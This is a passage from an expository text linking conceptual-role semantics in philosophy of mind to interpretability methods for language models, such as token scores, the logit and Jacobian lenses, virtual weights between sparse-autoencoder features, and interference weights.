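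Philosophers call this consequence "holism". In *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), Laakso and Cottrell define it to mean that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that holism would make communication, language learning, psychological explanation and scientific progress impossible. No two people share all their beliefs, so under holism no two would mean the same thing by a word.

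The most direct solution is to say that only some connections define a meaning. "Vixens are female foxes" would be part of what "vixen" means, while "vixens raid henhouses" would be a fact about vixens. This requires a principled distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and many philosophers since W. V. Quine have doubted that anyone can draw one. Block does not rely on this distinction. He argues that if only definitional inferences counted toward meaning, "cat" would mean the same as "dog", because the inferences that tell the two apart, such as "can probably purr", are not definitional.

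A network has the same problem. If an interpreter kept only the links from X and Y to Z, X and Y would be indistinguishable, since each raises Z by 1. Their links to tokens distinguish them, but an interpreter would have to solve Papineau's puzzle before calling those links definitional.

Another option is to count all the connections but give some more weight than others. Edges seem well suited to this because they have measurable strengths. But a strong edge need not be one that matters to meaning, and different systems can assign different weights. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who both care whether philosophers and engineers are well read. One thinks being well read is important for philosophers and the other thinks it is important for engineers, and there is no principle for deciding how similar this makes their concepts.

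Block answers by replacing the question of whether two meanings are the same with a scale of similarity, much as decision theory replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. This gives a sensible result in the invented network, where X has nearly the same role after the change as before. Counting the paths through Z, each unit of X's activity raises "00FF00" by 2 and "green" by 0.5 before the change, and by 2 and 0.4 afterwards.

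Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, doubt that similarity can replace sameness. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter which respect that is. Zircons resemble diamonds, but people who want a diamond don't usually want a zircon, so to explain what someone does, we need to know which of the two they have in mind. Similarity is also not transitive. Cats resemble leopards because both are felines, and leopards resemble explosions because both are dangerous, but cats do not resemble explosions.

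Their standard is whether similarity can support a full theory of meaning, including truth conditions and translation. Interpreters often need less. The three Arabic-script features from the small model have similar enough roles that an interpreter can treat them as interchangeable when predicting whether the text is in Arabic, but not when predicting which of them will fire on the first half of a two-token letter. Saying that two features have similar roles is useful when the interpreter also says how they are similar.

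### Comparing positions across networks

The philosopher Paul Churchland brought the dispute about similarity to neural networks. In his state-space semantics, each unit in a layer supplies one dimension of a space, so a pattern of activity is a point in that space. Things the network treats alike correspond to nearby points, and a point's content depends on its position relative to the others. His example was a space for faces, where faces that people judge similar are close together. He drew it with three dimensions but thought that at least twenty would be realistic.

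Fodor and Lepore asked how positions in different spaces could be compared. In their example, one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that the second person's space lacks. They argued that similarity between spaces with different dimensions is undefined, and that Churchland had therefore only restated the problem of how people with different beliefs can share a concept.

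Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives the dimensions their meaning. If a concept's content is its position relative to a dimension, the dimension can't get its content from the concept. Lewis's method removes this circle, but it still needs some old terms to start from. Churchland, as Fodor and Lepore read him, came to rely on causes in the world, so that a redness dimension means red because red things affect it. They replied that dogs affect the concept *dog* too, so this theory would make positions in the space unnecessary. The corresponding suggestion for network features is to label each one by whatever excites it. This works for the Arabic-script feature, but not for a feature whose strongest examples have no common theme.

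Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell agreed with Fodor and Lepore that state-space semantics makes meaning depend on relations, but denied that this rules out comparison. They presented their method in 1998 and published a fuller account in 2000. It compares distances between points, and ignores what the dimensions are. Give the same *m* stimuli to two networks, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the patterns that stimulus *i* produces in each. For every pair of stimuli, compute

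$$d^X_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert, \qquad d^Y_{ij} = \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert$$

and then correlate the two lists, each of which has $m(m-1)/2$ entries. The result does not change if one of the spaces is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, and the networks can have different numbers of units.

They tested the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light readings across the visible spectrum. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples as decimal numbers, binary digits, bumps of activity spread over several units, or only a serial number. They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units (the units between input and output).

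Hidden-layer distances correlated above 0.87 between networks that shared an encoding. Between networks with different encodings, they correlated above 0.8 for the binary, decimal and bump encodings, and somewhat less when one of the networks had learned from serial numbers. Part of this agreement was already in the inputs. Before any training, distances in the decimal and bump encodings correlated at almost 1, and distances in the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6.

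In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the hidden-layer distances of networks that shared an encoding but differed in size had a mean correlation of 0.934, both for decimal inputs and for serial numbers. These distances correlated with the input distances at only 0.232 for decimal numbers and 0.333 for serial numbers, so the hidden layers were not copying their inputs. The correlation between decimal networks and serial-number networks was only about 0.3, which they attribute to shorter training.

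The experiments therefore support the claim about size better than the claim about senses. The task also contributed to the agreement, because all the networks learned the same five categories, and a network that does this will tend to put samples of one color close together. The comparison also required the researchers to know which points in the two spaces came from the same sample. The method thus compared the layers between stimuli and output categories that the networks already shared.

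Churchland called the result a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused neural spaces, whose dimensions are neurons, with semantic spaces, whose dimensions are the properties by which someone classifies things. They argued that a way to match brain states would not automatically match contents. They imagine someone who judges rocks by hardness, color and weight, but also considers them more animate than turtles. Even if this person's space contains all the dimensions of an ordinary person's space, their concepts of a rock seem different.

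That example counts against Churchland's proposal to fit a smaller space inside a larger one, but it is less of a problem for Laakso and Cottrell's measure. A dimension for animacy would move rocks closer to turtles and lower the correlation, so the measure would reflect the difference. It would not determine how low the correlation can go before the concepts count as different, which is the same question that came up about Nebraska.

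Fodor and Lepore's point about function bears more directly on edges. Suppose a pattern in a group of neurons causes an animal to flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections among themselves, were part of a larger brain, the pattern might no longer cause flight, because that depends on what else they connect to. An interpreter who describes a feature only by its links within a small neighborhood could likewise misjudge its effect, since links outside the neighborhood could alter or cancel it.

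Other researchers have since found limits to comparing systems by their distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how such comparisons can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. Landau and Keren make a similar criticism of recent claims that large models are converging on one picture of reality. Those claims rest on the finding that different models place the same inputs in similar arrangements. Landau and Keren argue that such an arrangement does not determine what any state in it represents, and that researchers also need to look at how later parts of the system use the state. The edges leading out of a feature are evidence of that use.

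### Role semantics for language models

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, argued that language models probably capture important parts of meaning because meaning comes largely from conceptual role. They concluded that researchers can't determine whether a model has meanings from its architecture, training data or training objective, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. On Block's two-factor view, such an examination could establish only one of the factors, since a model's states could have the right roles without referring to anything. Harman would also want to examine how those roles involve things in the world.

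Inferential roles can also be found in how a model treats sentences, instead of in its internal states. *Inferential Role Semantics for Natural Language* (Blouw, 2017) trained a neural network on pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other. Given "Some kids are wrestling on an inflatable raft", the network generated sentences that should follow, and then sentences that should follow from those, forming a small web of inferences around the starting sentence. The links in this web are between claims, and examples of good inferences supply a standard of correctness. But the web describes the meaning of a sentence that people already understand, and does not interpret any unit inside the network.

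Beckmann and Queloz come closer to treating links between features as something like inferences. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. At the lowest level, a feature connects the different ways one thing can appear in text. At the next, the model learns factual connections between features, such as the one between Michael Jordan and basketball player. At the highest, the model replaces a collection of memorized facts with a circuit that computes the principle behind them. They describe all three as functionally analogous to human understanding, but stress that models differ radically from people because models often run several mechanisms in parallel for one task.

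Sellars would have recognized the link from a "Michael Jordan" feature to a "basketball player" feature as an intra-language move, meaning an inference within a language. An interpreter can call it that because both features already have names. When a feature has no name, the same measurement supports only the weaker claim that activity in one feature raises activity in another by a certain amount.

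## Input and output tokens as fixed reference points

Tokens can serve as fixed reference points for describing a language model's features by their relations, because identifying a token doesn't require interpreting the network. A model's developers fix its vocabulary, the complete list of its tokens, before they train it. Each entry has a number and stands for one string of characters, such as "36". The vocabulary of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, has 256,000 entries. Researchers may disagree about what a feature detects, but they can look up any token by its number.

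The embedding and unembedding tables each have one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Training sets the numbers in these vectors, but it can't change which token a vector belongs to. Token names are therefore old terms in Lewis's sense, and a feature that lines up with one of these vectors has a fixed reference point.

### Scoring a feature against every token

Comparing a feature's encoder vector $e$ with the embedding $E_t$ of a token $t$ shows how strongly that token, by itself, switches the feature on. Comparing its decoder vector $d$ with the token's unembedding $U_t$ shows how much the feature raises that token's score:

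$$\text{input score}(t) = e \cdot E_t \qquad\qquad \text{output score}(t) = N(d) \cdot U_t$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. $N$ is the rescaling the model applies to its final vector before the unembedding.

In the invented network with the tokens "#", "grass", "00FF00" and "green", the vectors could look like this:

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| Embedding of "#" | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
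| Embedding of "grass" | 1, −1, 0, 0 |
| Unembedding of "00FF00" | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Unembedding of "green" | 0, 0, 1, −1 |
| Encoder of X | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Decoder of X | 0, 0, 0.75, 0.75 |
| Encoder of Z | 0, 0, 1.33, 0 |
| Decoder of Z | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 |

The input score of X for "#" is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and for "grass" it is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Without the rescaling, the output score of X is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 for "00FF00" and 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 for "green". In the interpreter's theory, these scores are the strengths of X's links to the tokens. Z has an input score of 0 for both input tokens and an output score of 0.5 for both output tokens, so neither score distinguishes one token from the other.

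In a real model, a researcher computes both scores for every token in the vocabulary and looks at the highest-scoring tokens for each. This doesn't require running the model on any text, but each score measures only the direct connection between a token and the feature. The input score leaves out everything earlier layers add to the token's embedding before it reaches the feature, and the output score leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature's contribution.

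### The logit lens

The output score comes from a method called the logit lens, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) credits to nostalgebraist (2020). The method multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding, as if the model had already finished, to get a provisional guess at the next token. When GPT-2 read a text ending in "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess at an intermediate layer was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to the correct "oregressive". Multiplying one feature's decoder vector by the unembedding, instead of the whole stream, gives the tokens that the feature promotes. The input score applies the same idea at the input end of the model.

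The logit lens works because layers add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. However, the 2023 paper found that the method fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that models may represent the same thing differently at different depths. A feature in an early layer can therefore strongly affect the model's prediction of a word and still have a low output score for that word.

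### How many features line up with tokens

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed both scores for every feature in published SAEs for three open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested whether the tokens at the top of each list belong together, using three criteria that they selected from 23 candidates:

- Spelling. The top ten tokens need few single-character edits to turn one into another, as with "http", "HTTP" and "https".
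- Embedding similarity. The model's own vectors for the ten tokens point in similar directions.
- Concentration. A few of the top 100 tokens have much higher scores than the rest, which Liu and Deng measure by entropy.

They call a feature "semantic" if it passes all three. One such feature in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another promotes "Ex", "exh" and "EXC", which are related only by spelling, so a "semantic" feature need not have a topic.

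Averaged over layers, 24.01% of the features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.62% of those in Gemma-2-9B passed on their output scores. These numbers depend on where Liu and Deng put the cutoffs. The three measures vary smoothly from feature to feature, with no gap that would separate good lists from bad ones. Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median for one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model for output scores and near the beginning for input scores, and used it for all the other layers. They also tried looser cutoffs (the 25th percentile of that layer) and stricter ones (the 75th). The table gives the average percentage of features that passed:

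| Model | Output: loose | Output: median | Output: strict | Input: loose | Input: median | Input: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4 | 24.0 | 9.9 | 48.8 | 24.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5 | 25.6 | 10.0 | 44.9 | 25.2 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4 | 20.8 | 6.9 | 12.5 | 8.9 | 3.2 |

The share of Gemma features that line up with output tokens thus ranges from a tenth to a half, depending on the cutoff. The ranking of layers by pass rate is more stable. For output scores, it was nearly the same at every cutoff, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking at the median cutoff. For input scores, the correlation fell as low as 0.72.

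In both Gemma models, the pass rate is high in the first layers, lower in the middle and high again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rate for input scores is very high in the early layers and negligible after the first third of the model, while the pass rate for output scores starts near zero and climbs to over 50% at the last layer.

The difference arises because Gemma uses one table as both embedding and unembedding (tied embeddings), whereas Llama-3.1-8B has two separate tables. In Gemma-2-9B, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors also point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. An early feature that reads the token "ice" will therefore tend to have a high output score for "ice" as well. It is clearer in Llama that early features mostly recognize tokens and late features mostly predict them.

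Liu and Deng checked the lists by showing the top five tokens of each feature to another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asking whether they expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the three criteria with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the test left out borderline features, which met only one or two of the criteria. It also shows only that the lists are coherent, since the judge had no information about what the features do in the model.

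To test that, they took 100 semantic features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they ran the model on the prompt that activated it most, set its activity to zero, and measured how much the score of its top token changed. They did the same for a non-semantic feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of almost the same length. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features, depending on the layer, and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the non-semantic features. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs.

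These results support the output scores, but less strongly than the size of the gap suggests. The features in each pair were matched on decoder length but not on activity, and the semantic feature was probably more active because the prompt was the one that activated it most strongly. In the last layers, the result is also nearly guaranteed because little of the network remains between the feature and the unembedding. The result at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B is more informative, since removing a semantic feature there still changed the score of its top token by a median of 1.36, compared with 0.04 for its partner.

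### Features that line up with no token

At the median cutoffs, roughly three-quarters of the features in the Gemma models fail on their output scores, and the failures are most common in the middle layers. Around layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 1% of features pass on either score.

Some of these features help direct attention. Each attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token position from the residual stream, and a position gathers information mainly from positions whose keys match its query. Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the next layer's query and key matrices, then simulated how the features would divide their attention among one another. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its attention went to ten keys. On average, 54% of the features in a layer of Gemma-2-9B qualified, but only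 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. The simulation is unrealistic because all the features in the dictionary compete at once, while only a few hundred might be active in real text. But when Liu and Deng removed query specialists during real runs, the attention pattern changed more than when they removed other features, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer. In most layers of the Gemma models, non-semantic features interact more strongly with attention than semantic ones, although the two groups overlap substantially.

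A feature that affects where later layers attend can have a clear effect without promoting any word. The words then depend on the information at the attended positions. The feature's relational description would list the features whose keys it matches, and some of those may correspond to tokens.

Other middle features can be linked to a token through a chain of features. Z has an input score of 0 for "#", but X has a score of 2, and each unit of X raises Z by 1, so "#" raises Z by 2 × 1 = 2. The description "excited by the feature that '#' excites" includes an unnamed feature, but it starts from a token that anyone can look up. The "_6 + _9" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku can be anchored in the same way, by tokens such as "36" that excite the features feeding it.

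Chains are harder to use than direct scores. Multiplying the weights along a chain works only while every feature in it is active. Errors also multiply, and some of the weights may be interference that plays no useful part in the model's behavior. The number of chains also grows quickly with length. If each feature had 50 neighbors that mattered, 125,000 three-step chains would lead to a single feature.

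### Adding up the routes to the output

On the output side, an interpreter can measure the total effect of all the chains without tracing each one. Anthropic researchers do this with the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the method, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces it to general readers.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it shows how much each entry of the final residual vector changes when an entry of the vector at layer $\ell$ changes slightly. The researchers compute it for a thousand prompts, including effects on later token positions, and average the results into one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. To read a vector $h$ from that layer, they apply

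$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If later layers changed nothing, $J_\ell$ would leave $h$ as it is, and the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

In the invented network, the logit lens gives X an effect of 1.5 on "00FF00" and 0 on "green". But X also raises Z by 1, and Z then adds its own decoder vector. For each unit of X's activity, the final vector changes by

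$$(0,\,0,\,0.75,\,0.75) + 1 \times (0,\,0,\,0.5,\,0) = (0,\,0,\,1.25,\,0.75)$$

The unembedding turns this into 2 for "00FF00" and 0.5 for "green". The Jacobian lens recovers these totals because Z is active on both inputs, so averaging over inputs doesn't change the effect.

The researchers applied the method mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. As the model wrote the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

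They also tested whether the words correspond to causes of the model's answers. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. When they replaced the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. In a stricter test, they split the model's whole internal vector for a concept into a combination of 16 lens directions, which contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. Swapping the first part put the substitute among the top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5%, even after they scaled both changes to the same size.

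In middle layers, the Jacobian lens links internal states to words better than the logit lens does. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens also recovers readable content at earlier layers where the logit lens does not. The tuned lens from the 2023 paper is another correction, which trains a separate map for each layer to match the model's final predictions. According to the Anthropic researchers, it tends to skip to the model's answer and miss the intermediate steps.

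The improvement helps only some features. The results are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Only a small fraction of SAE features have decoder vectors that line up with the lens directions, and most of the rest are low-level syntax and bookkeeping features. Averaging over prompts also hides the effect of a feature that makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, as a feature that directs attention might. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write has no direction of its own.

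The words also need some interpretation. After the model read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens gave "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", almost none of which appeared in the list. Together, these tokens indicate a general area of meaning, and an interpreter who took each one literally would wrongly conclude that the model was thinking about submarines.

### When the two ends differ

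Removing a feature tests its effect on the output but not which inputs activate it. Liu and Deng acknowledge that their ablations leave the input scores untested. A more direct test is to feed tokens to the model and record whether the feature fires. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated system called DAFI that can do this with almost the entire vocabulary, placing each token in a very short text.

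An online database's examples for one feature in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B were mostly the English word "the". DAFI found that the feature also fired on "Nel", "Nella" and "Nei", which are Italian forms of "in the", and on related forms in French, Arabic and other languages. Another feature in the same layer fired on none of the 255,994 tokens when each appeared alone. When each token followed "Despite", the feature fired on 39 of them, including "flawless", "soundness" and "reassurance". An input score for single tokens would probably miss this feature, but an interpreter can still anchor it to tokens by giving an ordered pair.

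DAFI's main purpose is to compare what activates a feature with what the feature promotes. A language model describes each, and writes a third description of how the two are connected. To test the first description, the model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. The description passes if at least 80% of the prompts in each group behave as expected. To test the second, the system amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more or less likely. If a description fails, the system revises it, for up to ten rounds.

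Of 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 had both an input and an output description that passed. For 29% of these, the two descriptions expressed the same concept. For example, one feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks". For 64%, the concepts were different but connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", and another responds to terms for currency and promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". For the remaining 7%, nobody could establish a connection. For example, a feature in the first of the five layers responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

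The exact percentages are uncertain. A language model assigned the categories and the researchers reviewed them, but when two people with SAE research experience independently labeled 40 features, they agreed on the category for only 70%. Most such disagreements would probably be about whether concepts like "tourism" and "Malibu" count as the same, which has no clear answer. The output descriptions also include effects through later layers, which the output score leaves out, so DAFI doesn't show how often the direct input and output scores disagree.

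Still, the finding matters for anyone who labels features by what activates them, because most of these labels would leave out what the feature promotes. A relational description can include both what activates a feature and what it promotes, without having to explain the connection. "Excited by 'progress', promotes 'whilst' and 'enquiry'" precisely describes the layer 0 feature, even if no single word covers it. Researchers have used prediction trials to test a separate question, whether a list of promoted tokens also helps someone predict when a feature will fire.

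### From tokens to the things they name

The vocabulary fixes which string of characters a token is, but not what the string means. "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" look like travel destinations to a reader who already knows they are places. Someone who had never seen a human language could use a description listing these tokens to predict which strings the network will produce, without learning what the strings refer to.

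More tokens narrow the interpretation, but it still relies on the reader's knowledge of how people use the words. "Blocks" could refer to toys or buildings, and "mortar" could be a weapon, but together with "limestone" they suggest masonry. A network's links to text could encode much of the same knowledge, since the network learned from text in which people used these words, but those links would still connect strings to other strings.

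Putnam's Twin Earth story applies to networks too. Suppose people on the two planets, where "water" names different liquids, have written exactly the same texts and train the same network on them from the same starting point. The two networks would have identical features with identical links to the token "water", so a description anchored in tokens would fit both. Only a long-armed description, which includes the liquid itself, could distinguish them.

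Some models also take images as input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an example in which the Jacobian lens shows Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizing a face in an image. A photograph of a face is formed by light from that face, so it connects a feature to the world without depending on anyone's choice of words. This is closer to Sellars's language-entry transitions than anything a text-only model does. But a researcher who uses images as anchors has to decide what each image shows, because no list specifies this the way a vocabulary specifies which token has number 5,000.

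## Reading the weights that join one feature to another

The score that links an input token to a feature has a counterpart for pairs of features. The inner product of an earlier feature's decoder vector and a later feature's encoder vector is the amount that one unit of the earlier feature's activity adds to the later feature's score. This is the virtual weight between them. It acts like a connection, although the network doesn't store it as a parameter:

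$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s$ is the decoder vector of the source feature *s* and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the target feature *t*. In the invented network, X has the decoder vector (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75) and Z has the encoder vector (0, 0, 1.33, 0). The virtual weight is 0.75 × 1.33 = 1, which is the link "X raises Z by 1" in the interpreter's theory. With a cross-layer transcoder, an interpreter first adds up the source's decoder vectors for the layers between the source and the target.

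### A connection that doesn't depend on the text

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) showed that one transcoder feature's direct contribution to another on a given token is the source feature's activity multiplied by the virtual weight. The activity varies by token, but the weight is fixed once the transcoder is trained.

They explain why reading virtual weights is useful with the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that this feature helps to activate a later one. The experiment doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another text, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating the later one. Virtual weights give the answer for all texts, at least for direct effects. A definition by role needs claims that hold for all texts, such as "X raises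 Z by 1".

The weight covers only the direct route through the residual stream, leaving out effects that pass through other features or that attention carries from one token position to another. Its size also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale for each feature. A researcher can double a feature's encoder vector and offset and halve its decoder vector without changing what the dictionary computes, but this doubles every weight into the feature and halves every weight out of it. Ranking a feature's outgoing connections by size therefore makes sense only if the target features share a common scale.

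### Interference

Suppose the invented network has another feature, V, in the same layer as Z, with the encoder vector (0, −4, 1, 1). The virtual weight from X to V is 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so V would rank above Z among X's strongest connections. But X is active only on "#", where the token itself contributes −4 to V's score and X contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3. The total is −1, so V stays off. V is on for "grass", but X is off there, so the weight of 1.5 never changes what the network does.

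An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) traces such weights to superposition, using small networks trained to copy their inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. But in some of these networks, training arranges the features in groups of five that share two dimensions, like the corners of a pentagon. The directions are 72° or 144° apart, so if each vector has length 1, a feature has a weight of 1 to itself, 0.31 to two of the others and −0.81 to the other two. When only one feature is active, a small negative offset cancels the 0.31 and the ReLU function removes the −0.81, so the network still copies the input correctly. Someone who saw only the weights might wrongly conclude that each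 feature exists partly to suppress two others.

Results from Bricken and colleagues' model suggested that interference weights are not always small enough to remove with a cutoff, because the plausible and implausible connections of its feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues later reproduced the overlap in a network that compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. They describe their note as very preliminary and ask readers to put low confidence in its claims.

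Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 18-layer language model. One of its features, which they labeled "Say a game name", promotes the names of games. Many of the features connected to it by the largest virtual weights were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

They then sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their connections joined two features that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among extremely large positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, since the sample could have missed rare texts where these connections matter. Unused negative weights are even weaker evidence, because a strong negative weight may be what keeps its target off.

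*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) offers a partial explanation for large overlaps of this kind. It concerns SAEs that use the same directions for encoding and decoding, with every direction scaled to the same length. Training pushes the directions of features that are active together toward right angles, but it doesn't do this for every pair in the dictionary. Overlaps between features that are never active together can persist because they do no harm. Training may have a similar effect on features in different layers, but the result for SAEs doesn't establish that.

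### Weighting by co-activation

One remedy is to scale each virtual weight by how active the two features are together. Ameisen and colleagues describe two ways of doing this. The simpler one, which Dunefsky and colleagues also used, is expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\; V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activities of the source and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens of a large body of text. $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ equals 1 on tokens where the target is active and 0 elsewhere, so ERA is the source's average direct contribution, counting only tokens where the target is active.

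Features often respond to a mixture of things when they are only weakly active, so Ameisen and colleagues preferred to give more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. The result is target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activity, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activity.

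Suppose the invented network reads a text in which half of the tokens are "#" and half are "grass". X has an activity of 2 on "#" and 0 on "grass", and Z has an activity of 2 on both. The average of $a_Z\,a_X$ is (2 × 2 + 2 × 0) / 2 = 2, and the average of $a_Z$ is also 2. The TWERA of the connection from X to Z is therefore (2 / 2) × 1 = 1. X and V are never active together, so their TWERA is 0.

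Now add a feature U, in the same layer as Z, with the encoder vector (0, 2.7, 0.1, 0.1). X's virtual weight to U is only 0.15. On "#", the token contributes 2.7 to U's score and X contributes 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, so U has an activity of 3. On "grass", U is off. The table shows X's three connections, in the text above and in a text where "#" makes up only a tenth of the tokens:

| Connection | Virtual weight | ERA, half "#" | TWERA, half "#" | ERA, a tenth "#" | TWERA, a tenth "#" |
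|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to V | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| X to U | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Both measures remove V. For the "Say a game name" feature, ranking by TWERA also filtered out many unrelated features. It kept the most interpretable connections from the original list, those to another "Say a game name" feature and an "Ultimate frisbee" feature, and many more of the top connections made sense.

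Ameisen and colleagues have two reservations about TWERA. One is that it does more than remove interference. Many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the ranking relies heavily on co-activation. For example, in the text with few "#" tokens, U ranks above Z although X supplies only a tenth of U's activity. X and U fire together mainly because "#" excites both. The order of X's connections therefore differs between the two texts, even though the network's weights are the same. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also criticizes TWERA because it depends on the dataset behind the co-activation statistics, which makes it unreliable as a purely weight-based method.

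TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If X suppressed a feature so effectively that the two were never active together, TWERA would be 0, just as it is for the meaningless connection to V. But such suppression can matter a great deal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and for questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features, which affects whether the model attempts an answer. A filter based on co-activation would tend to discard such connections.

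Limiting the analysis to one narrow task avoids some of these problems. Ameisen and colleagues took the 10,000 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable without rescaling. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8" features. The researchers had at first mistaken a "_6 + _9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because such sums follow it in the text. The connections help to tell the two apart, since one feeds the other. This approach works only when researchers can define the task in advance, and they have no basis for choosing a task if they don't know the feature's topic.

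### Testing the ranking by removing features

A ranking may look sensible to an interpreter and still fail to identify what matters to the model. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested this on three image-recognition transformers: CLIP, DINO and a model trained on labeled images. They trained cross-layer transcoders on each and ranked connections in three ways: by virtual weight, by how often both features were active, and by the product of the two. Then, for each of 50 image classes, they took the ten upstream features with the strongest connections and fixed their activity at its average. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly:

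| Model | Unchanged | Random features | Top by weight | Top by co-activation | Top by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Trained on labels | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In all three models, the product found more important features than either of its parts did, so the virtual weights contain information that co-activation alone lacks. The smaller differences mean less, since disabling random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06. The experiment is good evidence that the ranking finds features that matter. But because it removed whole features rather than single connections, it is only indirect evidence that the features affect one another as the weights indicate.

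### A transformer small enough to check

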